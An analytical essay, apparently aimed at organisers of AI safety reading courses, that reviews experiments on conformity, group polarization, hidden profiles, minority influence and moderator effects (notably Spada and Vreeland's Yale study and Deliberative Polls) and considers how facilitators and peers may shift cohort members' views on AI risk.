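Forecasts about AI are harder to check than the length of a line, so Muzafer Sherif's experiments of the 1930s are a closer comparison. A small, stationary light in a dark room appears to move, and Sherif asked people to estimate how far. People who judged alone each settled on their own range. When two or three people called out their estimates together, the estimates converged. Macmillan's *Group Decision Making* describes the results as middle-of-the-road judgments in which individuals' extreme estimates cancelled out. The groups reached these judgments without any discussion aimed at a consensus.

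Sherif also had people judge in a group first and then alone, and they largely kept to the group's range. Rohrer and colleagues reported in 1954 that people retested a year later still kept to it. In 1961, Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell tested whether a group's estimate would persist after the people who introduced it left. They started with confederates who greatly exaggerated the movement, then replaced the members one at a time. The exaggeration lasted for several "generations" after the last confederate left, but it shrank until the newcomers' estimates were back to normal.

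Sherif's experiments are another reason not to treat private acceptance as a sign of learning. Participants sincerely adopted a group estimate of how far a light had moved and kept it when they were alone, although the light never moved and they had no real evidence about it. If the members of a cohort all put the risk of catastrophe at about 15% after eight weeks, and still do a year later, they could have learned something or just settled on a shared number.

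Like Sherif's participants, cohort members are uncertain and say their estimates aloud, and like some of his groups, they meet repeatedly. This kind of influence doesn't require confederates. But cohort members also exchange arguments and can learn that people outside the group disagree with it, while Sherif's participants had only one another's estimates. Jacobs and Campbell's result may be relevant to courses that recruit facilitators from past participants. Participants could pass on an early facilitator's unusually high or low estimate after that person has left, though it should fade if new members bring their own views.

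Macmillan's *Conformity* lists conditions that make people more likely to conform. Several describe newcomers in the first week of a course quite well: they have to answer in front of the group, have not yet committed to a different view, find the question hard, doubt their own knowledge and want to belong. The list also includes a unanimous group of at least four or five, which is the condition a cohort is least likely to meet. A facilitator can remove the lack of prior commitment by asking members to write down their estimates, with reasons, before anyone speaks.

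### Discussion among people who already lean the same way

Like-minded groups that discuss a question often polarize, rather than moving toward the middle as Sherif's groups did. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni asked French secondary-school students for their attitudes toward President de Gaulle and toward Americans. The students rated a set of statements individually, discussed each one until their group agreed on a rating, and then rated them individually again. Their favourable views of de Gaulle became more favourable, and their unfavourable views of Americans became more unfavourable. The shift persisted in the final individual ratings, so it was more than a compromise to reach agreement.

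EBSCO concludes from this study that groups are likely to polarize when a subject involves people personally, which judging lines hardly does. *Social Psychology* (2015), a chapter of the introductory textbook *Psychology*, describes a 1970 experiment by Myers and Bishop that showed polarization in both directions. Discussing racial issues increased prejudice in a group of high-school students who were already prejudiced and reduced it in a group who were not. Discussion should likewise make a cohort of worried members more worried and a cohort of sceptics more sceptical, even if both use the same curriculum.

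Researchers dispute whether new arguments or comparison with others causes the shift. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis of the experiments found support for both explanations but larger effects for arguments. Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization* cites it as confirming that polarization is real. The larger effect of arguments is mildly reassuring for courses, because a new argument at least gives members something to evaluate, even if a like-minded group supplies mostly one side.

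In the two experiments in *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*, with 455 undergraduates, the opposing halves of evenly split groups mostly came together. The groups' averages also polarized in the usual way, but this shift was small compared with the convergence. The halves converged less on popular discussion topics, which fits the idea that arguments cause the movement, since people who have already heard both sides of a debate have little to learn from each other. Newcomers to AI risk probably know few of the arguments on either side, so an evenly split cohort of them might converge more than a similarly split group of experts.

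Brauer and colleagues traced part of the shift to people repeating their own opinions. They controlled how often members talked about an issue and how often they heard the others do so. When they examined what people had said, they found that repetition had a stronger effect in groups whose members repeated each other's arguments and used them in their own. A facilitator who hears one member restate another's point about deceptive AI systems in week five could easily mistake this for progress, when the group has only become more confident in an argument it already had in week two.

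Cohorts resemble these groups more than Asch's. They hold real discussions on subjects that members care about, and courses that recruit people who are already worried about AI will often produce cohorts whose members lean the same way. The main difference is that Moscovici and Zavalloni's students had to agree on a rating, while cohort members can end a session still disagreeing. This probably weakens the pressure to agree, but members can still hear each other's arguments and opinions.

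### What members know but don't mention

Discussion should be most useful when members know different things. In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus tested whether groups use such knowledge. Groups of four students chose among three imaginary candidates for student president, one of whom was clearly the best on the full information. When every member received all the information, groups usually chose the best candidate. In other groups, each member received only some of that candidate's good points, so a different candidate looked better to most people. These groups could have identified the best candidate by pooling what they knew, but most talked mainly about the facts everyone had received and chose the wrong one.

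Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. In 2012, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of such tasks and found that groups mentioned far more of the information all members had than of the information only one member had. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone had the full information.

In a cohort, the information everyone shares is the week's reading. For example, a group might be discussing an essay that predicts very rapid AI progress. One member used to work in a chip factory and knows how long such a factory takes to build, which might be a serious objection to the essay's timeline. If the group behaves like those in the experiments, it will spend most of the session on the essay's own points, and the construction time may never come up. Members will then leave with views that depend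 more on the curriculum, and less on each other's knowledge, than the organiser would expect from a discussion course.

The comparison is limited because Stasser and Titus's students had to choose a candidate, and the experimenters had arranged the facts so that one choice was correct. A cohort doesn't usually vote, no one can say whether its view of AI risk is right, and it meets partly to discuss the common reading. Its members also meet again, so someone who didn't mention the factory in week two can do so in week three. A facilitator can make this more likely by asking what each member knows from work or study that the reading leaves out. The question wouldn't favour either side, and any change of view that followed would be easier to trace to something the members had learned.

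### Dissenters, real and assigned

A minority can influence a majority too. In 1969 Moscovici, Elisabeth Lage and Martine Naffrechoux reversed Asch's arrangement by placing two confederates among four real participants and showing the group blue slides. When the confederates called every slide green, the participants said green in about 8% of their answers, compared with about 1% when the confederates sometimes said blue. Even the consistent minority had much less influence than Asch's majorities.

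Simply Psychology's *Moscovici and Minority Influence in Psychology* says that Moscovici saw consistency as the most important part of a minority's behaviour, but that confidence, appearing unbiased and resisting pressure also matter. It adds that a minority usually influences the majority by giving it new information, which leads people to re-examine their views and privately accept the minority's. Papastamou and Mugny, in *Psychologisation, conflit, et influence minoritaire*, stress that a minority has few other means of influence, because it has no power over the majority and others rarely recognise its competence.

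When cohort members move toward a respected facilitator's view, they may be deferring to expertise or seeking approval. Neither explanation is very plausible when they move toward the view of an unpopular member with no special standing, so that member's arguments probably had something to do with it. Consistency is a less reliable sign that a member's arguments are good. A sceptic who gives the same answer every week may have thought it through or may not have listened, and Moscovici's consistent confederates were wrong about the colour of the slides.

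Facilitators who have no sceptic in the group sometimes appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the prevailing view whatever they believe. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared groups containing someone who sincerely disagreed with groups containing a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter stimulated original thinking better than any of the three versions of the role they tested. The experiment measured the ideas people produced, so it doesn't show which kind of dissent would leave a cohort with more accurate views of AI risk.

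Asch's experiments suggest another limitation of assigned dissent. His students became more independent when they had a partner, and as far as they knew, the partner meant what he said. If a facilitator asks a member who is worried about AI risk to spend ten minutes arguing that it is exaggerated, the others may hear objections they wouldn't have thought of. But a member who privately agrees with those objections has no evidence that anyone else does, and may say nothing once the exercise is over.

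An organiser with a few sincere sceptics among the applicants could therefore place one in each cohort, which gives every group a real dissenter but leaves each sceptic facing the majority alone, roughly as Asch's student did. Placing the sceptics in pairs would give each an ally, as Moscovici's confederates had, but some cohorts would then have no sceptic.

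## Field experiments on moderators and discussion leaders

Most laboratory groups have no leader, so researchers can't use them to measure how much influence comes with running the discussion. That takes a field experiment in which researchers randomly assign each group's leader or the side the leader takes. The one that most resembles an AI safety cohort took place at Yale in 2007, when students in a politics course met in small groups with a moderator to discuss what coursework should be required of them.

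### The Yale experiment

For *Participatory Decision Making*, the political scientists Spada and Vreeland (2010) let the 107 students in Vreeland's introductory course settle two of its requirements by majority vote. The students voted on whether to write three short papers or one short and one long, and on whether to take a single exam on the whole course or a midterm followed by a final on the later lectures. The results were binding, and the students did not know they were taking part in an experiment.

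Spada and Vreeland randomly divided the students in each class section into groups of four to six, for a total of 24 groups. Students then stated their preferences on a confidential form. Each group discussed the papers for 15 minutes and voted by secret ballot, then did the same for the exams. Twelve graduate students acted as moderators, each leading between two and five groups. None had ever taught anyone in the groups they led, so they had no power over grades.

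Spada and Vreeland also randomly assigned each moderator to be neutral or to favour one of the options, and did so again for the second discussion. Moderators assigned to favour an option read out short statements at the start, halfway through and at the end. Otherwise they could only nod at points on their side and shake their heads at points against it. Those favouring the long paper said that coming up with ideas is the hardest part of writing, and that the professor would let students use the short paper as a draft of the long one. Those favouring three short papers said that two good short papers might take less time than one long one. Neutral moderators explained the choice and ended by praising the points made on both sides. Spada and Vreeland write that the neutral moderators also made three statements, but the published script has no halfway statement for them, so they probably spoke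 less.

Students changed their preference in 15 of 90 cases (17%) when the moderator was neutral, in 25 of 66 (38%) when the moderator argued for an option they had not chosen beforehand, and in none of 58 when the moderator argued for the option they already preferred.

### What the secret ballot rules out

Public compliance is an unlikely explanation for the result. Neither the moderator nor the rest of the group would see the ballots, so a Yale student who wanted to please the moderator could have agreed aloud and then voted the other way. A student who voted for a long paper out of politeness might also have had to write one. The ballots weren't completely anonymous, since Spada and Vreeland could match each vote to the student's earlier form, but the students had no obvious reason to think the professor cared which option they chose.

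Students voted right after the moderator's final statement and weren't asked again later, so we don't know whether their new preferences lasted. Some of those who changed their minds may also have had a good reason, such as realizing that the long paper is less work than it seems if they can reuse a short paper as a draft. Spada and Vreeland point out that their moderators both endorsed an option and argued for it, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. A moderator who said only "I'd pick the long paper", without arguing for it, might have had much less influence, or nearly as much.

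### Which students changed their minds

The overall percentages combine students who were very unlikely to change their preference with others who were almost certain to. Before the discussion, about 80% of the class favoured three short papers, and a similar majority favoured having a midterm. A few students were indifferent, and nearly all of them picked a side when they voted, which counted as a change. The table divides the counts in the 2010 paper by students' initial preference.

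| Preference before the discussion | Changed, neutral moderator | Changed, moderator argued for another option | Changed, moderator argued for the same option |
|---|---|---|---|
| The popular option | 1 of 69 | 10 of 49 | 0 of 53 |
| The unpopular option | 6 of 13 | 7 of 8 | 0 of 5 |
| Indifferent | 8 of 8 | 8 of 9 | – |
| All | 15 of 90 | 25 of 66 | 0 of 58 |

The zero in the last column appears to be weak evidence for Spada and Vreeland's conclusion that moderators were considerably better at reinforcing opinions than at changing them, although they called it their most striking result. Nearly everyone in that column held the popular view, and students with that view hardly ever changed their minds with a neutral moderator either. The only sign of reinforcement comes from the five students with the unpopular view, who all kept it, but they are too few to support much of a conclusion.

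The clearest effect is in the top row. When a moderator argued for the unpopular option, 20% of the students who had preferred the popular one abandoned it, compared with about 1% under a neutral moderator. If cohorts work similarly, a worried facilitator might have little visible effect on a cohort that is already worried, because its members would have stayed worried anyway. A sceptical facilitator could change several people's views there. An organiser who looked only at cohorts that already agreed with their facilitators might conclude that facilitators have no influence.

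### How reliable the result is

The 214 cases are two votes from each of 107 students. The two votes are not independent, because the same people discussed both questions with the same moderator, and the first discussion may have affected the second. In the first discussion alone, 15% of students changed with a neutral moderator and 34% when the moderator argued for another option. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from 0.1 to 39 percentage points, so the true effect could be very large or close to zero.

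Even that interval is probably too narrow. It comes from a t-test that treats every student as a separate trial, although whole groups shared a moderator and a discussion. If one student makes a persuasive case for the long paper, four others hear it, and their votes may all change for the same reason. The regressions in the 2010 paper correct for this by calculating margins of error by group, and the effect on switching to the unpopular option is still statistically significant in both votes. The effect on switching to the popular option is less certain, partly because only about 20 students in each vote could have switched to it. Margins of error calculated by group also tend to be too small with only 24 groups.

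*Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Spada and Vreeland, 2013), the later journal article, compares final votes instead of changes. The long paper received 17% of the votes in groups with a neutral moderator and 37.5% where the moderator argued for it. Support for having a midterm was 94% with a neutral moderator and 74% where the moderator argued for the single exam. Support for three short papers was also higher, by 14 points, where the moderator favoured them, but those groups had more supporters to begin with (88% compared with 76%). Adjusting for initial preferences reduced the gap to 7 points, which was no longer statistically significant.

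Unlike the earlier paper, the journal article doesn't adjust its margins of error for grouping. Spada and Vreeland argue that this is unnecessary because they assigned students to groups at random. But random assignment only makes the groups similar before they talk. Each moderator's script applied to a whole group, and members' votes may have become more alike during the discussion. A standard correction multiplies the variance of the estimate by

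1 + (group size − 1) × intraclass correlation

Suppose the intraclass correlation after discussion was 0.2. With 4.5 students per group, the variance would be 1.7 times larger and the confidence interval about 1.3 times wider. The interval for the 20.5-point effect on the long-paper vote, originally just above 0 to 41 points, would then run from about −6 to 47. The value of 0.2 is invented, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on this correlation, which the article leaves out. Together, the two papers give decent evidence that moderators can move people toward an unpopular option, but only a rough idea of how far.

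The discussion topic also limits how well the findings apply to AI safety cohorts. A preference for three short papers can't be true or false, whereas whether AI systems are likely to acquire harmful goals is a question of fact, however hard it is to answer. Students had good reason to trust their own judgment about which coursework suited them, and Spada and Vreeland think this made them harder to persuade. Newcomers to AI risk have less to go on and might be easier to influence, but they also have less reason to settle the question by the end of the session and can leave undecided.

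### Moderators compared with peers

Spada and Vreeland also compared the moderator's influence with that of the other students. They used a regression to simulate how likely a student was to switch to the long paper as the share of other group members who had initially favoured it rose from none to all. The moderator's estimated effect was larger than the peers' until about half of the others favoured the long paper, and smaller after that. The margins of error overlapped throughout, so the data don't establish which was stronger. Only 16 of the 107 students initially favoured the long paper, so few groups can have had many supporters of it, and the estimates for such groups are mostly extrapolation.

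Spada and Vreeland concluded that a moderator is "not just another voice in the crowd". They may be right, but the moderators also had prepared arguments and spoke first and last, making their final statement just before the vote. A student with the same script and turns might have been just as persuasive. Spada and Vreeland considered planting students with assigned opinions, which would have tested this, but they didn't know enough undergraduates well enough to keep the plan secret.

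Moderators could also affect the vote without taking a side. In randomly chosen groups, they limited the length of each turn and gave everyone a chance to speak before anyone spoke twice. Students in these groups were 17 points more likely to vote for the long paper, close to the 21-point effect of a moderator arguing for it. The rule had no clear effect on the exam vote, so the result for the long paper may be due to chance. If it is real, a rule that looks neutral can help whichever side would otherwise get less time. In a cohort of eight where one member doubts the reading, going round the table could give that member an eighth of the discussion instead of a single remark near the end.

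### Leaders in São Tomé and Príncipe

The Yale moderators followed a script, and some told Spada and Vreeland that they felt paralysed by it. In *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2011) studied leaders who were free to act naturally. The study was first published in 2006, before the Yale experiment. It examined a national consultation in São Tomé and Príncipe, where citizens met in groups to discuss the country's economic priorities. The organisers chose leaders at random from a pool of public officials and civil society figures, and randomly assigned some to more than one group.

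Groups with the same leader tended to reach more similar conclusions than groups with different leaders. In many cases, differences between leaders accounted for more than a third of the variation in what groups concluded. The organisers assigned leaders at random, so this can't be explained by, say, more worried communities choosing more worried leaders.

A figure like this should be compared with what chance alone would produce. In a hypothetical study where 20 leaders each ran two groups and had no influence, differences between leaders would still account for about 49% of the variation on average, because the mean of two groups varies a lot by luck. That percentage falls as each leader runs more groups. The same problem would affect any study of AI safety facilitators who each lead only one or two cohorts. Humphreys and colleagues provide a confidence interval for their figure and a note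 on how to interpret it, along with their data.

Random assignment also did not establish why leaders mattered. The groups' conclusions tended to match their leaders' preferences, which suggests that leaders steered groups toward those preferences. But those preferences were not randomly assigned. A leader who wanted more spent on schools might also have been older, better known or more talkative than one who wanted more spent on roads, and any of those differences could have affected the group.

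The timing of the survey is another weakness. Leaders stated their preferences a week after the meetings, so some may have adopted their group's conclusions. Ordinary measurement error usually makes an effect look smaller than it is, but this kind can make it look considerably larger. Humphreys and colleagues thought such an error unlikely, because leaders would have to be both highly influential and easily influenced. But a leader with no strong opinion could fit both descriptions by letting the first confident speaker dominate the meeting, which would affect the outcome, and then coming away convinced by that speaker.

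The results also describe what groups concluded together, not how members would have voted in private, so they can't show how many people went along with the leader without being persuaded. The Yale experiment addresses that limitation and also assigned the leaders' positions, but it restricted what leaders could do. A trial could combine the strengths of both by randomly assigning facilitators with known views to cohorts and letting them teach as they normally would.

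### Expertise, style and disclosure

In a 2012 laboratory experiment by Ji Young Park, which Spada and Vreeland describe as building on their method, moderators were more persuasive when participants saw them as more expert. John Fulwider found in 2005 that people were more likely to change their opinions in groups with a moderator than in groups without one. But Cynthia Farrar and colleagues compared active with passive moderators and found no robust differences in participants' policy views. The moderators in their study didn't express opinions, so an active style may matter little unless the leader also takes a side.

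Four of the twelve Yale moderators were teaching assistants on the course, though they led only students they didn't teach. When they argued for an option a student hadn't chosen, the student changed their choice in 11 of 23 cases, compared with 14 of 43 for moderators from outside the course. Instructors may have more influence, but the difference is well within the margin of error. The gap was larger between moderators who rated their own ability as high (18 of 37) and those who rated it as moderate (7 of 29). Spada and Vreeland didn't set clear standards for these ratings or assign moderators by ability, so this gap may reflect something else about the moderators or their groups.

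A facilitator who says "I think the risk is high" might have more influence than one who keeps quiet, because participants take the opinion as evidence. But stating the opinion could also reduce the facilitator's influence. Spada and Vreeland cite earlier research on persuasion in which people became more resistant once they knew that a speaker meant to persuade them, and they recommend warning participants that moderators can influence them. If a facilitator spends 20 minutes on one argument and two on the reply, participants who know the facilitator is worried about the risk can allow for that, while those who don't know may assume the time given to each argument fairly reflects its merits.

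We can't tell these possibilities apart from the Yale experiment, because the moderators revealed their preference by arguing for it. A better test would have some facilitators state their view without defending it, some present arguments for it without saying what they think, and some do neither. If people learned mainly from the arguments, facilitators who only state their view should have little effect.

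Spada and Vreeland suggest that professional moderators, who often have training in conflict resolution, may prefer consensus and steer groups away from polarization. They offer this as a possible reason why discussions without a moderator tend to polarize in the laboratory, while Deliberative Polls, which are organised public discussions with neutral moderators, tend not to. This is only a guess, since the two settings differ in many other ways. In a cohort, a facilitator who has no opinion on AI risk but likes to end discussions in agreement could make members' views more alike without pushing them toward either side.

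### How an AI safety facilitator differs

An AI safety facilitator usually knows far more than the participants do. By contrast, the Yale moderators had never designed a course, and the information in their statements was already available to the class. Park's result suggests that a facilitator's expertise would increase their influence. This influence could be greatest on questions that participants are least able to check for themselves, such as what a technical experiment on deceptive AI showed.

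Facilitators also have much more time. Eight weekly sessions of two hours add up to 16 hours, while the Yale groups talked for half an hour in total. The Yale effect shouldn't be scaled up in proportion, because facilitators may express most of their opinions in the first few sessions, and members who get to know them may learn which opinions to discount. But a facilitator can return to an argument after members have had a week to think about it, which wasn't possible with three scripted statements.

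The Yale moderators had nothing to offer students who agreed with them, but leaders elsewhere sometimes have. Spada attended meetings in Porto Alegre, Brazil, where citizens help decide the city's budget, and saw moderators warn that people who criticised the city government would get no money for their projects. Nothing suggests that AI safety facilitators make threats, but some can recommend a participant for a job or a grant. A participant who pretends to agree in the hope of such help would have no reason to vote that way in a secret ballot like Yale's.

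A facilitator can answer objections, choose which questions to ask and decide when to move on, while the Yale moderators could only read, nod and shake their heads. Spada and Vreeland therefore suspect that their experiment understates the influence that moderators who take sides have elsewhere. But the Yale moderators had instructions to argue for only one option. A facilitator who believes the risk is high can give the best argument against that view, or admit that a participant's objection has no good answer, which could leave some members less worried than before the session.

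## Field studies of moderated discussion groups, including groups on AI risk

The Yale moderators took sides because Spada and Vreeland told them to. Organisers of public discussions usually train their moderators to keep their opinions to themselves. If the members of such groups still move toward one another, the moderator's opinion is unlikely to be the cause, so these events give some idea of how the other members and the reading material can influence opinions without it. Most of the events were about politics, but a few were about AI, including two long projects in which people argued about whether it will cause a catastrophe.

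### How a Deliberative Poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed Deliberative Polling to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had studied and discussed it. Organisers survey a random sample of the population, invite people from that sample to an event, often lasting a weekend, and randomly assign those who attend to small groups. Everyone receives a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. Each group discusses the proposals with a trained moderator, who keeps the conversation civil and stops anyone from dominating it. The groups also question experts or politicians with opposing views. Participants then answer the survey questions again in private.

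The groups don't have to reach a verdict. Organisers discourage shows of hands and statements such as "I prefer option A", though members can say what they expect option A to achieve. Someone who changes their mind has little to gain socially, because nobody else in the group needs to know.

An AI safety cohort also discusses set material with a facilitator, and it usually ends without a verdict. But its members applied to join, organisers may have grouped them by experience, and the curriculum need not give both sides equal space.

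### Little polarization in 21 polls

Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions*, tested whether Deliberative Polls produce the changes that critics of group discussion fear. They combined 21 polls from Britain, the United States and elsewhere, with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Each group discussed several issues, which gave 2,601 pairs of a group and an issue. They put all attitudes on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral, and calculated three measures for each pair:

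- Homogenization is the fall in the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between a member's view and the group's average.
- Polarization is the movement of the group's average away from 0.5, toward the end of the scale it already leaned to.
- Domination is the movement of the group's average toward the initial average of its more advantaged members, meaning men, the better educated or the better off.

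Members' views became more alike in about 60% of the pairs, but the standard deviation fell by only 0.013 on average. In a group of 20, that could happen if two people at opposite ends of the scale each moved a tenth of the scale toward the middle. Groups polarized in 45% of the pairs, slightly less often than they moderated, and on average they moved 0.022 toward the midpoint. They moved toward their advantaged members a little less than half the time. Participants did change their answers, though, by about a fifth of the scale on average.

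Luskin and colleagues reason that if people mainly seek approval and avoid disagreement, all three changes should be common and fairly large. If people mainly weigh arguments, each change should happen about as often as its opposite. They conclude that participants mostly weighed arguments.

The measurements are more convincing than this inference, because influence in different groups can cancel out. If a persuasive supporter of a policy wins over one group and an equally persuasive opponent wins over another, the average across the two shows no movement, even though each group followed one member. The result therefore rules out a general tendency toward extremes or toward the views of the advantaged, but particular people could still have strongly influenced individual groups.

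An organiser could adapt the domination measure to AI safety cohorts by replacing the advantaged members with the facilitator. A cohort whose average risk estimate rises from 10% to 14% would score +4 if its facilitator started above 10% and −4 if its facilitator started below. If the average score were well above zero across many cohorts whose facilitators held different views, that would be evidence of facilitator influence. But if nearly all the facilitators were more worried than their cohorts, a curriculum that made participants more worried would produce the same result.

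### Random seating in 19 cities

On 26 June 2010, nearly 3,000 Americans spent a day discussing the national debt at town hall meetings in 19 cities. The organiser, AmericaSpeaks, gave them factual reading material that represented liberal and conservative views. In each city, it randomly assigned people to tables of about ten, each with a moderator who stayed out of the argument. By chance, some tables had more conservatives than others, so researchers could test whether a person's tablemates affected their views.

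Their method would suit cohorts too. In its simplest form, it estimates the numbers in this equation:

final view = a + b × own initial view + c × average initial view of the others

The number c measures peer influence. If c were 0.2, two participants who both started at 10% would end 4 points apart if the first joined a cohort whose other members averaged 10% and the second joined one whose other members averaged 30%. Random assignment is essential because, if organisers put worried applicants together, someone with worried peers was probably already becoming more worried. The peers' average also has to be measured before the first session, because by the end each member has influenced the rest.

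The researchers used a more elaborate version that allowed for random error in people's answers and separated their general position on the left–right scale from their views on particular policies. Sitting with more conservatives moved people in a conservative direction, whether they had started as liberals, moderates or conservatives. People at the same table also tended to change their views on individual policies, such as cutting defence spending or introducing a federal sales tax, in similar ways, even after allowing for ideology. But conservatives at very conservative tables and liberals at very liberal ones did not show the additional shift that a law of polarization would predict. The causal results also held in data from an earlier event on health care in California.

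So a group can influence its members considerably without polarizing. In the averaging models discussed earlier, peers move members toward the group's initial average, and the average stays the same. An organiser who finds no polarization in a set of cohorts therefore cannot conclude that members had little effect on each other.

The researchers argue that pressure to conform doesn't explain the movement, because people completed the final survey privately and had no reason to show it to their tablemates. Privacy makes public compliance unlikely, but it doesn't show that good arguments persuaded people, since Sherif's participants also kept their group's estimate when they were alone. Each table also had its own moderator, so some of the similarity on particular policies could have come from how that moderator ran the discussion.

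### Why the Colorado groups polarized

Five years earlier, an experiment in Colorado had the opposite result. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie recruited 63 people from Boulder, a liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a conservative one. They divided the participants by city into ten groups, most with six members, to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The Boulder groups became more liberal on all three subjects, and the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative. Views within each group also became more alike. Both changes appeared in participants' anonymous answers, so they were not just compromises made to reach agreement.

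Unlike participants in Deliberative Polls, members of the Colorado groups already leaned the same way, tried to reach a common position, and had no balanced briefings or panels of opposing experts. Any of these differences could have caused the polarization, and other experiments give some idea of which mattered.

Trying to agree may not be the main cause of opinion change in discussion groups. *Small Differences that Matter* (Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville, 2014) describes a Finnish experiment on nuclear power in which some groups decided by secret ballot and others had to write a common statement. The two procedures produced no systematic difference in how opinions changed. Participants who wrote a statement learned more, perhaps because they had to work through the details together.

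Like-minded membership doesn't seem to be enough to polarize a group either. Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä grouped Finns with similar views on immigration and gave each group briefing material and a trained facilitator. The groups did not generally polarize, and people who began with negative views of immigration became more tolerant even in like-minded groups. The 19-city tables are weaker evidence for the same conclusion, because random seating in a mixed crowd rarely produces a table as uniform as a Boulder group.

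The most plausible explanation is therefore that like-minded people polarize when nothing brings in the arguments they lack. This fits persuasive arguments theory, because a balanced briefing supplies reasons that like-minded members don't have, and a moderator can make sure the group discusses them. None of these experiments varied every feature separately, so this is an inference from comparing them.

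On this account, a cohort of applicants who are already worried about AI resembles the Colorado groups in its membership and the Finnish groups in its facilitation. Whether it polarizes depends largely on the curriculum. If the curriculum includes the best sceptical arguments and the facilitator allows time to discuss them, the group may not polarize. If the readings and the members lean the same way, a facilitator who only keeps order is unlikely to prevent polarization.

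### Stating a position first

A small change to how a discussion begins can also affect how much members influence each other. On two evenings in March 2012, Baccaro and colleagues had 122 students in Geneva discuss whether foreigners who had lived there legally for at least eight years should have political rights. The students talked in 12 groups of nine to eleven for about 75 minutes. The moderators only managed requests to speak.

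In four groups, the moderator began by asking everyone to take a position and justify it. In another four, members introduced themselves, and the moderator asked them not to take a position yet. The remaining groups spent about 40 minutes on relevant values and facts before the moderator asked for positions. The table shows changes on a scale from 0 to 10, where higher scores mean more support for foreigners' rights.

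| | Position first | No position at first | Reflection first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of change, in either direction | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Average net change | 0.0 | −1.4 | +0.1 |
| Clear gain in factual knowledge | Yes | No | Yes |
| Difference in change for each point by which the others' initial median was higher | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

Opinions changed most when students held back their positions at the start, but these students showed no measurable gain in factual knowledge and made more empty contributions. An organiser who judged the discussions by how many opinions they changed would therefore have chosen the format with the least learning. How these students' opinions changed also depended heavily on who else was in the group. Those whose companions started out very favourable to foreigners' rights tended to become more favourable, while the rest tended to become less so.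 Baccaro and colleagues suspect that pressure to conform played a part.

The figure of 1.1 is probably too high. It would mean that students whose companions differed by one point at the start moved apart by more than one point, which is more influence than even complete conformity should produce. Part of the association could arise without any influence, because a student with an unusually favourable opinion has companions with less favourable ones, and unusually high answers tend to fall when people answer again. That problem affects all three formats, so it doesn't readily explain why the figure was so much lower when students stated a position first. Chance might explain it, since there were only four groups per format. The gap between 1.1 and 0.2 is about twice its standard error, which is modest evidence of a real difference, and the gap between 1.1 and 0.5 could easily be noise.

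The result seems to conflict with the design of Deliberative Polls. Luskin and colleagues think that discouraging people from announcing their preferences is one reason those groups don't become much more alike, yet in Geneva, group influence was weakest in the groups that announced them at the outset. But a public statement can both commit the speaker, who may not want to be seen backing down, and reveal the speaker's position to everyone else. If members state a position before they have heard much from the others, the commitment may protect them from the group's influence. Repeated shows of hands mostly reveal the majority's view to undecided people.

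Having members write private estimates before the discussion would separate these effects, because it records what they thought without revealing the majority's view. Writing an estimate down may also make members slower to accept a good argument, since the students who stated a position first changed their minds least. Reducing the group's influence helps members only if that influence was misleading them.

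### What the members say to each other

*The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change* (Westwood, 2015) examined transcripts from 15 groups in an online Deliberative Poll held before the 2004 American primaries. The 264 participants met by voice chat for five one-hour sessions. Coders recorded whether each statement addressed the whole group or a particular person, and how well the speaker justified it.

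About 75% of statements addressed to a particular person had a reasonably good justification, compared with 41% of statements to the group. On all four issues that Westwood tested, participants who received more justified arguments from more liberal peers moved further in a liberal direction. Arguments from more conservative peers had smaller associations with opinion change, on three of the four issues. Gains in factual knowledge did not predict who changed their mind, and people who started far from their group's typical view moved in a consistent way on only two issues.

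Westwood concludes that persuasion between individuals drives most of the change. This would be good news for cohorts, because it suggests that members respond to reasons rather than to the majority, but the arguments were not randomly assigned. A participant at the conservative end of the scale has mostly more liberal peers, so most arguments they hear will come from the liberal side, and they have little room to move except left. The published models don't adjust for participants' starting positions, so they could overstate the arguments' effect.

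Another Deliberative Poll had clear but unexplained effects. In May 2009, 348 people from across the European Union met near Brussels for three days to discuss immigration and climate change. *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment* (Sanders, 2012) compared them with 729 people who only answered surveys. Two months after the event, participants' support for immigration had risen from 5.47 to 5.79 on a 10-point scale, while the comparison group's had stayed at about 5.1. The importance participants gave to climate change also rose more than the comparison group's.

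Sanders tested five explanations: the kind of people who attended, greater knowledge, better discussions, pressure to conform to the group, and arguments from experts, politicians, other participants or the briefing. None worked consistently. He estimated 72 possible effects across the last four explanations. Four of these effects were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce, and one of those was in the opposite direction from what he expected. To test for conformity, he checked whether people who started above or below their group's average moved toward it. In general, they did not do so more than their own starting views would predict.

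This result is some evidence against strong group pressure, but the test was not very sensitive, because it compared only 25 groups and relied on participants' own ratings of discussion quality and the usefulness of arguments. People may not know what changed their minds. Asch's students, for example, underestimated how often they had yielded to the group. An exit survey that asks cohort members what influenced them most has the same problem.

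Participants in Brussels also came to identify more strongly as European and to think better of the European Union, although the EU was not one of the two set topics. Sanders suggests that meeting people from other countries in a friendly setting may have caused this, but notes that the effect did not appear in an earlier EU-wide poll. Members of an AI safety cohort could similarly come to think better of the AI safety movement because they enjoyed each other's company. A survey only about AI risk would miss this change, which might affect which sources they trust later.

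### Who changes places with whom

When a group's views become more alike, everyone may have moved partway toward the average, or some people may have changed sides. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called opinion mixing that separates these possibilities. It compares every pair of participants before and after the discussion. If Ana was more worried than Ben before and still is afterwards, they kept their order. The measure is based on Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that kept their order minus the share that reversed it. If everyone moves halfway to the average, every pair keeps its order and tau is 1. More reversals mean a lower tau and more mixing.

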